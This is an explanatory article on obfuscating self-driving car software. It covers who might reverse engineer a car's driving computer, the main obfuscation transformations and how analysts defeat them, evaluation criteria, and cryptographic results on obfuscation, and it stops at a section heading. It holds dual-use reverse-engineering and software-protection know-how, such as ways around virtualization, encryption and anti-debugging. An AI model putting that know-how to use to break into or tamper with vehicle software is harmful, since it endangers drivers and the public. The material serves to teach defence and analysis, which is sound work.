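# Code obfuscation for AI software in self-driving cars, and how far it resists reverse engineering

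## What is there to hide in a self-driving car's software, and from whom?

Code obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is harder to understand. An obfuscator, the tool that does the rewriting, might change a variable's name from `speed_limit` to `a7`. It might also replace the sum `x + y` with `x - ~y - 1`, where `~` flips every bit of a number. Both expressions give the same answer on any ordinary processor, but the second takes a reader slightly longer to understand. Software companies obfuscate games, phone apps and media players mainly to slow down reverse engineering, which is figuring out how a program or device works without its source code or design documents.

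Carmakers have a similar worry, because they sell each self-driving car with a computer that holds years of engineering and road data. The owner, or anyone who buys the computer second-hand, can open it. How well obfuscation could protect the contents depends on what they are and what the person opening the computer wants.

### One camera frame, from lens to brakes

The driving stack is the software that turns sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration. For more than two decades, engineers mostly built it as a pipeline of separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes their usual order. Suppose the front camera captures a parked van and a cyclist coming up behind it. Perception software finds and labels both, and estimates their positions and speeds, while localization software works out the car's own position on a map. Prediction software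 forecasts that the cyclist will probably swing out around the van in the next few seconds. Planning software picks a safe and comfortable path, in this case by slowing a little and steering a little wider. Control software converts that path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. The cycle then starts again with the next frame. Tesla's recent versions run about 36 cycles a second.

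A perception module typically passes on only a box around each object and a label for its type, and drops the rest of the scene (Kapse, 2026, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*). Kapse considers this loss a weakness for driving, but says the division into modules makes faults easy to trace. That division presumably helps an outsider too, since someone who finds the list of boxes in memory knows where perception ends and prediction begins.

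An end-to-end system replaces the pipeline with one neural network, trained as a whole to turn camera images into steering and acceleration. The network is a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by, called weights, are set by training, not written by a programmer. Tesla made the switch in 2024 with version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance software. This removed thousands of lines of rule-based C++ code, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Version 14 is roughly thirty times the size of version 12. Modular stacks also contain networks, especially for perception, but a competitor might find the rule for passing a cyclist in a few lines of their planning code. In an end-to-end network, that behavior may be spread across a great many weights, with no separate rule to find.

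Plenty of ordinary code remains, though. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, describes "end-to-end" as a term that has become overloaded. It applies the term to systems that keep an internal structure but whose parts are trained together around the final driving behaviour. NVIDIA's design with Mercedes runs an end-to-end model next to a classical rule-based stack, and a monitor switches to the rules when the model's confidence drops. Not all weights are secret either, since NVIDIA's own driving model, Alpamayo, which has around 10 billion of them, is open source.

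### What the computer stores

Four kinds of material are most important to hide: compiled code, weights, calibration data and cryptographic keys. Tesla's HW4 computer, which the company began fitting in early 2023, illustrates where the first two are used. It runs on Linux and has two processors, each with 20 general-purpose cores and three neural accelerators, according to *Real-time Object Detection and Associated Hardware Accelerators Targeting Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). In a machine of this type, the general-purpose cores run the compiled code, such as camera drivers, the checks that decide whether a feature is on, and any hand-written planning rules. Each accelerator is a grid of 96 by 96 units that multiply and add, and it reads weights from on-chip memory in every cycle. The same grid could run a network that sorts photos, so its ability to drive comes only from the weights. These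 must reach the grid as numbers it can multiply, whatever form they had in storage.

Calibration data record how each camera is mounted in a particular car and how its lens distorts the picture. A competitor has little use for them, but someone who alters them may change how the car drives. Cryptographic keys are long secret numbers that the car can use to prove its identity to the maker's servers or to decrypt files. In *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach*, a study of software protection, Basile, De Sutter and colleagues (2023) contrast algorithms, which can be large and abstract, with keys, which are just strings of bits. A key contains no logic to understand, so an attacker only needs to copy its bits.

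The computer also keeps records of its own driving, which matter a good deal after a crash.

Annex 5 of UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, lists threats that manufacturers must consider, including the extraction of proprietary software and cryptographic keys, falsified driving data, deleted event logs, fabricated control software and false parameters for functions such as braking. The annex prescribes access control against most of these threats and secure storage for keys, for example in dedicated security modules. It doesn't mention obfuscation or list model weights separately.

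### Reading a program without its source

Programmers write source code, which is text with meaningful names and comments. A compiler translates it into a binary, the machine code that a processor runs, and discards the comments and most of the names. For example, a planning rule might make the car brake if the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below two seconds. In the binary, this rule is a few instructions that load a number from memory, compare it with another, and jump to another part of the program if the first is smaller.

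A disassembler turns each instruction into a readable line, producing a very long listing. A decompiler goes further and reconstructs approximate source code, with conditions and loops, but it invents names such as `v12` and often gets details like variable types wrong. An experienced analyst (the usual word for anyone who reverse engineers software, whether a thief or a crash investigator) can still see a distance divided by a speed, then a comparison with 2.0, and guess the rule. Much of obfuscation aims to prevent this guess. A decompiler can't translate a file of weights, because the file contains no instructions.

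All of that is static analysis, which means studying a program without running it. Dynamic analysis means running it, often in a debugger, which can pause the program and show its memory, or in an emulator, which imitates the original hardware on another computer. Static analysis covers code that seldom runs, such as the response to a failed brake sensor, but the analyst has to work out what values the program would handle. Dynamic analysis shows the actual values, but only in situations the analyst can create, and driving software needs a stream of realistic camera frames before it does anything worth studying. Analysts therefore combine the two. In an example from Basile and colleagues, an attacker watches a running program for memory that looks random, a sign of encrypted data, then studies the code that produces it and finds the key there.

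### An attacker who owns the machine

A remote hacker starts with little access, such as a server's web page, and must find a mistake to get further. In a man-at-the-end attack, the attacker has the device and can inspect, run and change its software at will. A firewall can't stop someone who has the circuit board, and such an attacker can also switch off the operating system's own defences. Basile and colleagues conclude that the defender can rely only on protections inside the program and on remote servers. This applies slightly less to cars, because the carmaker also chooses the hardware and can have locks built into the chips.

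Someone who takes a single car's computer apart in a workshop may find a flaw that can be exploited by radio on every car of that model. It therefore helps to separate the phase in which an attacker develops an attack from the phase in which people use it, as Basile and colleagues do. Obfuscation affects the development phase almost exclusively.

### Who opens the computer, and what they need to learn

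A competitor who wants to copy a method has to understand more of the software than any other attacker. To reuse another firm's planning logic in a car with different sensors and brakes, engineers have to understand that logic, and obfuscation makes this harder. Copying the weights takes much less understanding. The competitor needs only the numbers and the layout of the network, though the result may work badly with different cameras. Legal protection may also be weaker for weights. The law firm Foley & Lardner's note *IP Considerations in Protecting Autonomous Vehicle Software with Patents and Copyrights* argues that trained models are not technically copyrightable, because data, not a human, "authored" them.

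An owner who wants to unlock a feature may need to learn almost nothing about how the software drives. Seoul Shinmun's *테슬라 ‘FSD’ 비인가 장치에 불법 제작까지…80명 무더기 송치* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Seoul police referred 80 people for prosecution for activating FSD in their Teslas with unauthorized devices, and seized 21 of the devices. Tesla builds the same computer into every car, even where FSD isn't approved. The devices reportedly connect to the CAN bus, the internal network that links a car's control units, and get around a regional software lock (Tom's Hardware, *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers*). Some suspects bought ready-made units, and one, an IT worker, built his own from information on the code-sharing site GitHub. Electrek put the price of such a unit at around €500.

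None of these drivers had to know how the network steers. Obfuscation might have slowed whoever first worked out how to get past the lock, but not the people who bought the resulting devices. Some owners told Electrek that they were stopped when Tesla detected the devices remotely and removed FSD from their cars.

A criminal needs to find only one usable flaw in a program, and a security researcher looks for the same flaw to get it fixed. UC San Diego's *2 million cars with anti theft systems installed by dealers* describes a 2026 case in which university researchers found that an anti-theft device could let thieves unlock car doors over Bluetooth. The manufacturer released a patch in July, and the researchers published their study partly because many owners didn't know their cars were vulnerable. The device isn't driving software, but the same problem would arise there, because code that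 is hard to read slows both criminals and researchers, and the maker can't limit that effect to criminals.

A crash investigator wants to know what happened in a single crash. In 2019 a Tesla whose driver was using Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system, killed a young woman in Florida and badly injured her boyfriend. Tesla said it didn't have the detailed data from the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker working with the plaintiffs found it within minutes in a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents. The recording showed that the system had detected a pedestrian about 116 feet away. Tesla later said that it had had the data on its own servers but had failed to find it. The hacker needed to know where the computer keeps its records and how to decode them, but didn't have to work out the driving logic.

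The distinction between static and dynamic analysis mattered in practice in that case. Tesla proposed powering the computer on to see what it held. The hacker vehemently opposed this because start-up triggers automatic processes, which can include software updates, and could have destroyed the evidence. In 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 percent liable and responsible for $243 million in damages. The hacker says Tesla has since tightened access so much that the same extraction would fail after a crash today, which suggests that controls against thieves can also keep investigators out.

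### How determined the analyst is, and what the maker wants

A determined analyst has the relevant skill, months to spend, a budget for equipment and physical access to the computer. A driver with €500 and a free evening has little of the first three. The hacker in the Florida case had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart, and works in a basement workshop with circuit boards and soldering equipment. A rival company could assign a team and buy spare computers in case it ruined some. Basile and colleagues want anyone planning a protection to grade attackers in a similar way, by money, expertise and tools. A weakness of this grading is that attackers can buy skill. The Korean drivers needed hardly any of their own once somebody else had done the hard part.

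The maker's goals also vary. The maker may want to keep the logic secret, prevent changes to the software, or simply delay the analyst, and obfuscation is best suited to delay. Basile and colleagues say that such techniques aim to slow man-at-the-end attacks and make them unprofitable, not to stop them completely. How much delay is enough depends on the secret. In their examples, the key to a live event has to stay secret for five minutes, and a master key should never leak. A planning method probably falls between the two, because the maker may have replaced it by the time a rival has spent two years extracting it.

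Obfuscation keeps a program's logic secret only until an analyst works through it, and it is even weaker at preventing changes. It does slow down someone who wants to disable a check, because finding the right code takes time. After that, changing a single instruction may be enough, and the analyst doesn't have to decipher the code around it. To stop a car from running the altered software, the maker needs another protection, such as an onboard computer that verifies the software's signature before running it.

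## How does obfuscation change a program?

An obfuscator can change almost anything about a program, as long as the new program behaves the same as far as its user can tell. Collberg, Thomborson and Low (1997) set this condition in *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations*. The new program may run slower, take more memory, or do extra things that the user never notices. The main transformations are easiest to follow on one short function.

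The function below, which is simpler than any real planner, applies the two-second rule. It works in whole centimetres and multiplies the speed by two seconds to get the shortest acceptable gap.

```
function should_brake(gap, speed):     // cm, cm per second
    limit = speed * 2                  // two seconds
    if gap < limit:
        log("gap too short")
        return 1                       // brake
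    return 0
```

At 72 km/h, `speed` is 2000 and `limit` is 4000. If the car ahead is 30 metres away, `gap` is 3000 and the function returns 1. Every version below returns the same value.

### Names, numbers and strings

The simplest step is to remove the names.

```
function f1(a, b):
    c = b * 2
    if a < c:
        f2("gap too short")
        return 1
    return 0
```

Some names survive compilation as symbols, which are entries in the binary that help debuggers or let one part of a program find another. Makers strip out the symbols that the program doesn't need to run. This adds no run-time overhead, and nobody can reverse it exactly because the information is gone. Analysts can partly make up for the loss with machine learning, which can now suggest useful names, even if they aren't the original ones (De Sutter, 2025, *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria*).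 Stripping also leaves the function's structure visible, including the comparison and the factor of two.

The log message is more useful to an analyst, who can search the binary for readable text, find "gap too short", and look up which function uses it. Obfuscators therefore encrypt strings, or replace each one with a small routine that builds it letter by letter. They can also encode numbers. Collberg and colleagues give the example of storing a number i as 8i + 3, which turns the 2 into 19.

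```
k = value stored in memory             // 19
function f1(a, b):
    c = b * ((k - 3) / 8)
    if a < c:
        f2(decode(s5))
        return 1
    return 0
```

A search for the message now finds nothing, and the threshold no longer appears as a 2. The code has to fetch `k` from memory because, if the source code fixed `k` at 19, the compiler could work out (19 − 3) / 8 and put the 2 back into the binary. De Sutter warns that compilers can undo disguised constants in this way. These changes do little against dynamic analysis, since a debugger paused at the multiplication shows a 2, and the decoded message appears in memory just before the program logs it.

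Variables can also share storage. Collberg and colleagues pack two 32-bit numbers into one 64-bit number, which for this function might be `z = 4294967296 * speed + gap`. Adding 5 to `z` then lengthens the gap by 5 cm, though the code has no separate variable for the gap. They rate this trick as fairly weak by itself, because the arithmetic on `z` suggests that it holds two values.

### Branches that never run

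An opaque predicate is a condition whose outcome the obfuscator knows but an analyst must work out. A standard example is the condition "x(x + 1) is even", which is always true because one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. It remains true if the product is too big for the processor to store, because the processor drops the leading bits and keeps the last bit, which determines whether a number is even.

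The obfuscator can use such a condition to guard a bogus branch. (From here on, the listings leave out the log message and the encoded constant, so that each change is easier to see.)

```
function f1(a, b):
    c = b * 2
    if (a * (a + 1)) % 2 == 0:         // always true
        if a < c: return 1
        return 0
    else:                              // never runs
        if a < c - b: return 1
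        return 0
```

The bogus branch contains a believable braking rule with a one-second threshold. Someone reading the code without running it has to work out which of the two rules is real. In a program with thousands of these branches, people and static analysis tools waste effort on code that never runs.

The trick is easier to detect by running the program, because the condition comes out the same every time. Van den Broeck, Coppens and De Sutter (2020), in *Flexible Software Protection*, consider all such one-way predicates easy to discover with dynamic analysis. But an analyst can't safely delete every branch that never ran. Collberg and colleagues give the example of a check for leap years, which looks just like an opaque predicate in most test runs. In a car, the check for a failed brake sensor would look the same. Obfuscators can also use two-way predicates, which pick between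 two equivalent but differently written versions of the code, so that both branches run.

A bigger weakness is that obfuscators tend to insert the same few conditions everywhere, so an analyst who has learned to recognise x(x + 1) can search for it. Collberg and colleagues suggest conditions based on pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses. The program builds two separate linked data structures and moves one pointer around in each. The two pointers can never be equal, but proving this from the code alone is very hard in general. Van den Broeck and colleagues build the condition from data structures that the program already uses, which in driving software might be the list of tracked vehicles. They found this much harder to spot and remove, but it adds overhead, so they recommend it only for sensitive code that doesn't account for most of the running time.

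### Flattening the control flow

Even without names, an analyst can learn a lot from the order and nesting of a program's branches. Control-flow flattening removes this structure. It cuts the function into blocks, puts them side by side in a loop, and adds a state variable that determines which block runs next. Code called the dispatcher reads this variable and jumps to the right block.

```
function f1(a, b):
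    state = 3
    repeat:
        switch state:                  // the dispatcher
            case 7: if a < c: state = 1
                    else:     state = 5
            case 9: return r
            case 3: c = b * 2;  state = 7
            case 5: r = 0;      state = 9
            case 1: r = 1;      state = 9
```

With a gap of 3000 and a speed of 2000, the function goes through states 3, 7, 1 and 9 and returns 1. A diagram of the original function shows a fork with two ends. After flattening, the diagram shows a hub with five spokes. Almost any flattened function has a similar hub-and-spoke shape, whatever it does.

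The blocks haven't changed, so `a < c` is still readable. The state numbers are visible too, and with only five blocks they are easy to follow by hand. Obfuscators therefore often compute the next state with an opaque expression instead of using a constant such as 7. This mainly hinders static analysis, since a recording of one run still lists the blocks in their true order, though only for the path that run took.

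Obfuscators can also blur the boundaries between functions. Inlining copies the body of `should_brake` into every place that calls it and then deletes the function, leaving no separate braking function to find. Outlining does the opposite, turning a stretch of unrelated statements into what looks like an ordinary function. Collberg and colleagues recommend using both and shuffling some statements between the two steps.

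### Disguising the arithmetic

Mixed Boolean-arithmetic (MBA) hides a calculation by mixing ordinary arithmetic with bitwise operations, which treat a number as a row of separate bits. XOR gives a 1 wherever two bits differ, and AND gives a 1 wherever both bits are 1. A well-known identity, which Quarkslab's *What theoretical tools are needed to simplify MBA expressions?* uses as its example, is

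x + y = (x XOR y) + 2(x AND y)

This is just column addition with the carries written separately. Take any one column of the two binary numbers:

- If both bits are 0, their sum is 0, and XOR and AND both give 0.
- If the bits differ, their sum is 1. XOR gives 1 and AND gives 0.
- If both bits are 1, their sum is 2. XOR gives 0, and AND gives 1, which marks a carry.

In every case, the column's sum is its XOR bit plus twice its AND bit, because a carry is worth twice as much as the column it came from. Multiplying each column's sum by its place value and adding the results gives the identity. For example, 5 is 101 in binary and 3 is 011. Their XOR is 110, which is 6, and their AND is 001, which is 1, so the total is 6 + 2 × 1 = 8.

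Processors store negative numbers in a form that lets the same addition circuit handle them, so the identity works for them too. The braking function can therefore add the negative of the limit to the gap and check whether the result is negative.

```
function f1(a, b):
    m = -(b * 2)
    d = (a XOR m) + 2 * (a AND m)      // same as a + m
    if d < 0: return 1
    return 0
```

For the usual inputs, `d` is 3000 − 4000 = −1000, and the function returns 1. The middle line still contains a plus sign, so the obfuscator can apply the identity again to that, then to the result, until one subtraction fills a page. It can also use other identities. For example, subtraction also equals (x XOR y) − 2(NOT x AND y). *Efficient Deobfuscation of Linear Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Expressions*, a 2022 paper, credits Zhou and colleagues with a method for generating new identities of this kind. The proof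 above suggests why this is feasible, since an identity built from sums of bitwise terms only has to hold for single bits.

MBA makes formulas harder to simplify, both for people and for software. Algebra software has rules for plus and times, and other software has rules for AND and XOR, but very few rules connect the two. *Deobfuscation of Semi-Linear Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) gives an expression full of eight- and ten-digit constants, and a reader could hardly tell that it always equals zero. However, specialised simplifiers now handle the most common type of MBA. The inputs and outputs also remain visible, so an analyst who runs the disguised addition with 5 and 3 still gets 8.

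Driving software does much of its arithmetic in floating point, the usual computer format for fractions. *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for Deep Neural Network Binaries with Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Obfuscation* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that MBA identities fail in this format. A floating-point number stores its sign, scale and digits in separate groups of bits, so combining two such numbers with XOR gives a meaningless result. Rounding can also make the obfuscated calculation's result differ from the original's. The example works because it measures the gap as a whole number, 3000 centimetres. A function that stored the gap as 30.0 metres would first need to convert it to a whole number, or use a more complex workaround like the one Hu and colleagues built for neural networks.

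### A private instruction set

Flattening leaves a function's original operations in the binary in a strange order, but virtualization obfuscation replaces them with bytecode. This bytecode is a list of numbers in an instruction set invented for just that program, and the obfuscator adds an interpreter to run it.

```
code = [17,0, 17,1, 60,2, 42, 8, 99]

function f1(a, b):
    args = [a, b];  pc = 0
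    repeat:
        op = code[pc];  pc = pc + 1
        switch op:
            case 17: push args[code[pc]];  pc = pc + 1
            case 60: push code[pc];        pc = pc + 1
            case 42: y = pop;  x = pop;  push x * y
            case 8:  y = pop;  x = pop;  push (x < y)
            case 99: return pop
```

The interpreter keeps its working values in a stack, where `push` puts a value on top and `pop` takes the top one off. The variable `pc` holds the position in the bytecode. Each `case` is a handler, the code that carries out one instruction. With the usual inputs, the first two instructions push 3000 and 2000. Then instruction 60 pushes 2, and 42 multiplies the top two values, which leaves 3000 and 4000. Instruction 8 checks whether 3000 is smaller than 4000 and pushes 1 for "true", and 99 returns it.

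A decompiler run on this version describes the interpreter but not the braking rule, because the rule is in the nine numbers of `code`, which the decompiler treats as data. To read them, an analyst first has to work out what each handler does, and the next protected program may use different numbers and handlers. Tigress, an obfuscator widely used in research, can generate arbitrarily complex instruction sets and offers eight ways to jump from one handler to the next.

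The interpreter itself is conspicuous, however. An, Lee and Cho (2026), in *Static Detection of Core Structures in Tigress Virtualization-Based Obfuscation*, looked for it without running the code. They took the block with the most exits to be the dispatcher, and the blocks it leads to as the handlers. In tests on three small programs (a bubble sort, a factorial and a Fibonacci function) with three of Tigress's dispatch methods, they found the dispatcher and the handlers every time. With heavy compiler optimization, they could no longer tell where the interpreter began and ended. The programs were toy examples, and the researchers worked from the compiler's intermediate code, which is easier to analyse than a finished binary. Finding the handlers also doesn't reveal what the bytecode means. Still, the results suggest that virtualization is much better at hiding what a function does than at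 hiding that the function is protected.

### Code that appears only at run time

Anyone with the binary can read all the versions of the function so far, however confusing they are. An obfuscator can also encrypt the function and add code that decrypts it just before it runs.

```
blob = encrypted bytes of should_brake

function f1(a, b):
    body = decrypt(blob, key)
    copy body into executable memory
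    return body(a, b)
```

A related method stores no copy of the function but includes a routine that generates its machine code when the program needs it. Either way, static analysis of the file finds the decryption or generation routine but no braking rule. The encrypted block also looks random, which tends to attract attention.

An encrypted function has to exist as ordinary machine code while the processor runs it, so an analyst can copy it from memory at that moment. Collberg and colleagues wrote in 1997 that encrypting code works only if decryption and execution both take place entirely in hardware. Some obfuscators decrypt one function at a time and erase it afterwards, which forces the analyst to collect the program in pieces. Code that seldom runs can be difficult to collect this way.

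### Combining layers

Obfuscators usually combine several of these methods. Collberg and colleagues noticed that several ways of rewriting a loop, each easy to undo on its own, became far harder to undo when applied one after another. De Sutter calls this layering the best practice.

The order of the layers affects what an analyst finds. An example on the Tigress website flattens a function and then virtualizes it. An analyst who gets through the interpreter finds bytecode for a flattened function, with a second dispatcher inside. If the function is virtualized first, the flattening applies to the interpreter. This may hide the interpreter's recognizable loop, but the bytecode is a plain translation of the braking rule. In a University of Arizona lab exercise, students virtualize a function, split the result into parts, flatten what remains, and then consider whether a virus scanner could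 still detect the virtualization.

Similarly, applying MBA before virtualization makes the bytecode longer and stranger, while applying it afterwards disguises the handlers, so that the multiplication in `case 42` no longer looks like multiplication. Encryption has to come last because the other methods can only rewrite readable code.

Some tools obfuscate source code before compilation, so the compiler may remove their changes when it simplifies the code. Others work inside the compiler or on the finished binary. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?*, a 2026 benchmark, uses tools from all three stages and combines up to six transformations in one program.

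Adding layers of obfuscation also multiplies the slowdown. Collberg and colleagues estimated that each level of interpretation usually makes code about ten times slower. Virtualizing the braking function twice could therefore make it a hundred times slower, which matters because it runs on every camera frame.

### Potency, resilience, stealth and cost

Researchers still judge obfuscation by criteria that Collberg, Thomborson and Low proposed. Their 1997 report listed potency, resilience and cost, and they added stealth in 1998.

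Potency is how much harder the code becomes for a person to understand. It is calculated as E(new) / E(old) − 1, where E is some measure of complexity. If E is the number of conditions, the original braking function has one and the version with the opaque predicate has three, so the potency is 3/1 − 1 = 2. This measure is flawed because adding `if 5 == 2` would also raise the score, even though any compiler would delete that line.

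Resilience was meant to fix this by measuring how well a transformation survives an automatic deobfuscator, based on the time needed to write and run such a tool. The scale goes from trivial through weak, strong and full to one-way. Removing names is one-way. The test on `a * (a + 1)` is probably trivial, because a tool can solve it without looking at any other part of the program. The pointer-based version would rate much higher.

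Stealth is how well the new code blends in with the old. The example has poor stealth because braking software doesn't need to check whether gap × (gap + 1) is even. A check that two sensor timestamps are in the right order would be less noticeable. Virtualization has the same problem on a larger scale, because an interpreter looks out of place in a planning module.

Collberg and colleagues define cost as the extra time and memory an obfuscated program needs. Their scale runs from "free", for a fixed extra amount, to "dear", for exponential growth. Taken literally, a tenfold slowdown would count as "cheap", because the extra time grows only in proportion to the original. Yet they describe virtualization as expensive, and that description would suit a self-driving car better than the scale does, because the car has to finish processing each frame on time.

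De Sutter keeps cost as a criterion but finds the definitions of potency, resilience and stealth unsatisfactory. De Sutter objects that resilience counts the effort of writing a deobfuscator, although anyone can reuse the tool once it is published, and that potency and resilience ignore what the attacker wants. The second objection seems especially serious for the braking function. Suppose a competitor only wants to know the time threshold and can run the function in isolation. They can set the speed to 2000 and try larger and larger gaps. The output changes from 1 to 0 at a gap of exactly 4000, which is two seconds of driving. This happens in every version above, because an obfuscator isn't allowed to change what the function does. A real planner has far too many inputs for such a simple test, but an obfuscator isn't allowed to change what it does either.

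Published measurements of obfuscation's strength also deserve some caution. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 571 papers and found only seven that both presented a new technique and tested how an attacker might adapt to it.

### Protections that come bundled with obfuscation

Commercial products often combine obfuscation with other protections, and it's easy to credit one with the effects of another.

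Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the key, and good encryption has a precise mathematical basis that obfuscation lacks. But a program that runs on the analyst's machine has to decrypt its secrets there, so the key must be somewhere the analyst can access. White-box cryptography is meant to hide the key by blending it into the code of the decryption routine, so that it is never stored in memory as a single number.

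Anti-debugging makes a program harder to observe. For example, `f1` could query the operating system for an attached debugger, or time a step that normally takes a microsecond, and exit if it finds a debugger or the step takes a second. This targets dynamic analysis, which most of the transformations above do little to prevent. It doesn't make the code harder to read, and an analyst who finds the check can try to disable it.

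Tamper checks detect changes to a program. The program might add up the bytes of `should_brake`, compare the total with a stored value, and stop if they differ. This would catch someone who edited the function to always return 0, but would not stop anyone from reading it. The maker has to calculate the stored value after all the obfuscation, since any later layer would change the bytes and make the check fail. In remote attestation, the program has to prove to the maker's server that it is unmodified. Obfuscation helps tamper checks mainly by making them harder to find.

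### The tools

Later experiments mostly use four obfuscators, and they differ in ways that affect how far a result applies to a car.

Tigress, from Collberg's group at the University of Arizona, turns C source code into obfuscated C source code. It offers every method described above, including virtualization and code generated at run time. Its *News* page also lists a checksum feature for detecting changes. Researchers like Tigress because they can switch on one transformation at a time and control its random choices with a number called the seed.

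Obfuscator-LLVM (OLLVM) works inside the LLVM compiler. It offers bogus control flow, control-flow flattening and instruction substitution, which swaps simple operations for equivalent ones. Its code is public, so analysts have had ample opportunity to study its patterns.

VMProtect and Themida are commercial products that work on compiled programs. Both are best known for virtualization but also add anti-debugging and tamper checks, so if an analyst fails against them, any of these may be the reason. They are used mostly on Windows programs for ordinary PCs, whereas Tesla's driving computer runs Linux.

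## Could any obfuscation hide a program completely?

Every version of `should_brake` so far contained something a patient analyst could use, such as a dispatcher, an interpreter or a decryption routine. For about 25 years, cryptographers have studied whether a better method could leave the analyst nothing to use. "Nothing" needs a careful definition, because anyone who has a program can run it and see its output.

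### Virtual black-box obfuscation

Suppose the carmaker kept the program on its own server, and an analyst could only send inputs and read the outputs. Virtual black-box obfuscation means that holding the obfuscated program reveals no more than querying that server would. *On White-box Cryptography and Obfuscation* (2008) lists several versions of this definition, the least demanding of which covers only yes-or-no questions about the program. It requires that for every efficient analyst A there is an efficient simulator S, limited to queries, for which

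| Pr[A(O(P)) = yes] − Pr[S^P = yes] | is negligible.

O(P) is the obfuscated program, and S^P means that S can query P but has no access to its code. The formula means that S can get any result from queries about as often as A gets it from the obfuscated code.

### The proof that no general method exists

In 2001 Boaz Barak and six co-authors proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no obfuscator can meet even this version for all programs. Their proof uses two short programs that share two secrets, `a` and `b`, each a long random number of, say, 128 bits.

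```
function C(x):
    if x == a: return b
    return 0

function D(P):                 // P is the code of a program
    if P(a) == b: return 1     // D stops P if it runs too long
    return 0
```

Program C returns `b` only for the secret input `a`. D takes another program's code, runs it on `a`, and reports whether the output is `b`. The analyst gets D and a second program, and has to determine whether the second program is C or one that returns 0 for every input.

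An analyst who can only run queries has almost no chance of telling whether the second program is C or the dud. Each guessed input has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being `a`, and on any other input both C and the dud return 0. Writing programs and sending them to D doesn't help either, because D returns 1 only for a program that turns `a` into `b`, and the analyst knows neither number.

An analyst who holds the code gives the second program to D as input. However thoroughly the obfuscator has scrambled C, it must still return `b` for `a`, because obfuscation can't change what a program does. D therefore returns 1 for C and 0 for the dud, so the analyst can tell them apart without understanding the code of either program. If D returned `a` instead of 1, this step would also reveal the secret, and running C on it would reveal `b`.

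So far the proof needs two programs, C and D. To get a single program that no obfuscator can hide, Barak and his co-authors merged them into one, with a switch that makes it behave like either C or D. The analyst copies the obfuscated program, sets the copy's switch to C, and feeds the copy to the original with the original's switch set to D. But real programs accept inputs of limited length, so the obfuscated code may not fit. The researchers solved this problem with a longer argument that relies on encryption.

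### What the theorem rules out

No vendor can keep a promise to completely hide whatever program it is given. But the theorem doesn't show that a particular piece of driving software is impossible to hide. C and D were designed only to expose each other, and no braking function takes other programs' code as input. In Communications of the ACM's *Better Security Through Obfuscation*, Amit Sahai, one of the theorem's seven authors, says that researchers "overinterpreted" the result and that many common forms of software could still be candidates for obfuscation.

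*On Quantum Obfuscation* (2016) notes that proofs of security exist for some limited kinds of function. The simplest is a password check. If a car stores only a suitably scrambled form of a mechanic's service password, someone who reads the code can do little more than guess passwords, which they could have done anyway.

In *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) showed that if a weaker kind of obfuscation exists for all programs, virtual black-box obfuscation fails for every family of pseudorandom functions when the analyst has certain extra information. Pseudorandom functions, which use a key to produce random-looking output, are basic parts of encryption. Under that assumption, the programs that can't be completely hidden aren't all contrived, and they include code that a carmaker would particularly want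 to hide.

None of these results concerns delay. An obfuscator that fails the definition might still cost a rival two years.

### A weaker promise

The weaker kind is indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). It requires that if two programs have the same length and always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated forms apart. For example, one engineer might write the braking test as `gap < speed * 2` and another as `gap < speed + speed`. If the two versions are padded to the same length and then obfuscated with iO, an analyst can't efficiently tell which version was used.

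The definition guarantees only that both versions will be equally hard to read, not that the two-second rule will be hard to find in either. It still has a useful consequence. Suppose another version of the program, equivalent and of the same length, hides a certain fact. Anyone who could extract this fact from the iO form of the original could also extract it from the iO form of the other version, because the two look alike. But then they could extract it from the other version itself, by obfuscating it first, which contradicts the assumption that this version hides the fact. So iO hides whatever any equivalent program of that length could hide, though nobody knows in general what that includes.

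iO is easy to achieve if efficiency doesn't matter. *On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation* (2017) mentions replacing the program with a table of its outputs. All equivalent programs have the same table, so it doesn't reveal which of them it came from. With two 32-bit inputs, the table for `should_brake` would have 2^64 entries and take up 2.3 million terabytes.

The first efficient construction with a convincing security argument came from Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*. "Efficient" here only means that the cost grows as a power of the program's size and not exponentially. They proved that iO exists if four mathematical problems are as hard as researchers believe:

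- A problem on elliptic curves, the objects behind many digital signatures, of a type that allows an extra operation called a pairing.
- Learning with errors (LWE), which means finding secret numbers from many linear equations that are each slightly off.
- Decoding random linear codes, where most of the equations are exact but a few are completely wrong.
- Telling true randomness from the output of a very simple generator, in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

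Schneier, a security expert, wanted to add caveats to the excited press coverage but still agreed that the assumptions "make real-world sense" (Schneier, 2020, *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*). A later version by the same three researchers does not rely on LWE.

Events in late 2026 made two of these foundations look slightly less secure. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography, but did not name it. According to *Here Are the Best Guesses About the Undisclosed Encryption Flaws* (Torpey, 2026), most credible guesses point to an attack on elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. If the attack only weakens these curves, longer keys might restore the security of the 2020 construction, but it would need even more computation. Anthropic has also published new quantum algorithms for lattice cryptography, which includes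 LWE. These affect extremely large lattices with a special structure, and no practical attack exists (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

### How far iO is from a car

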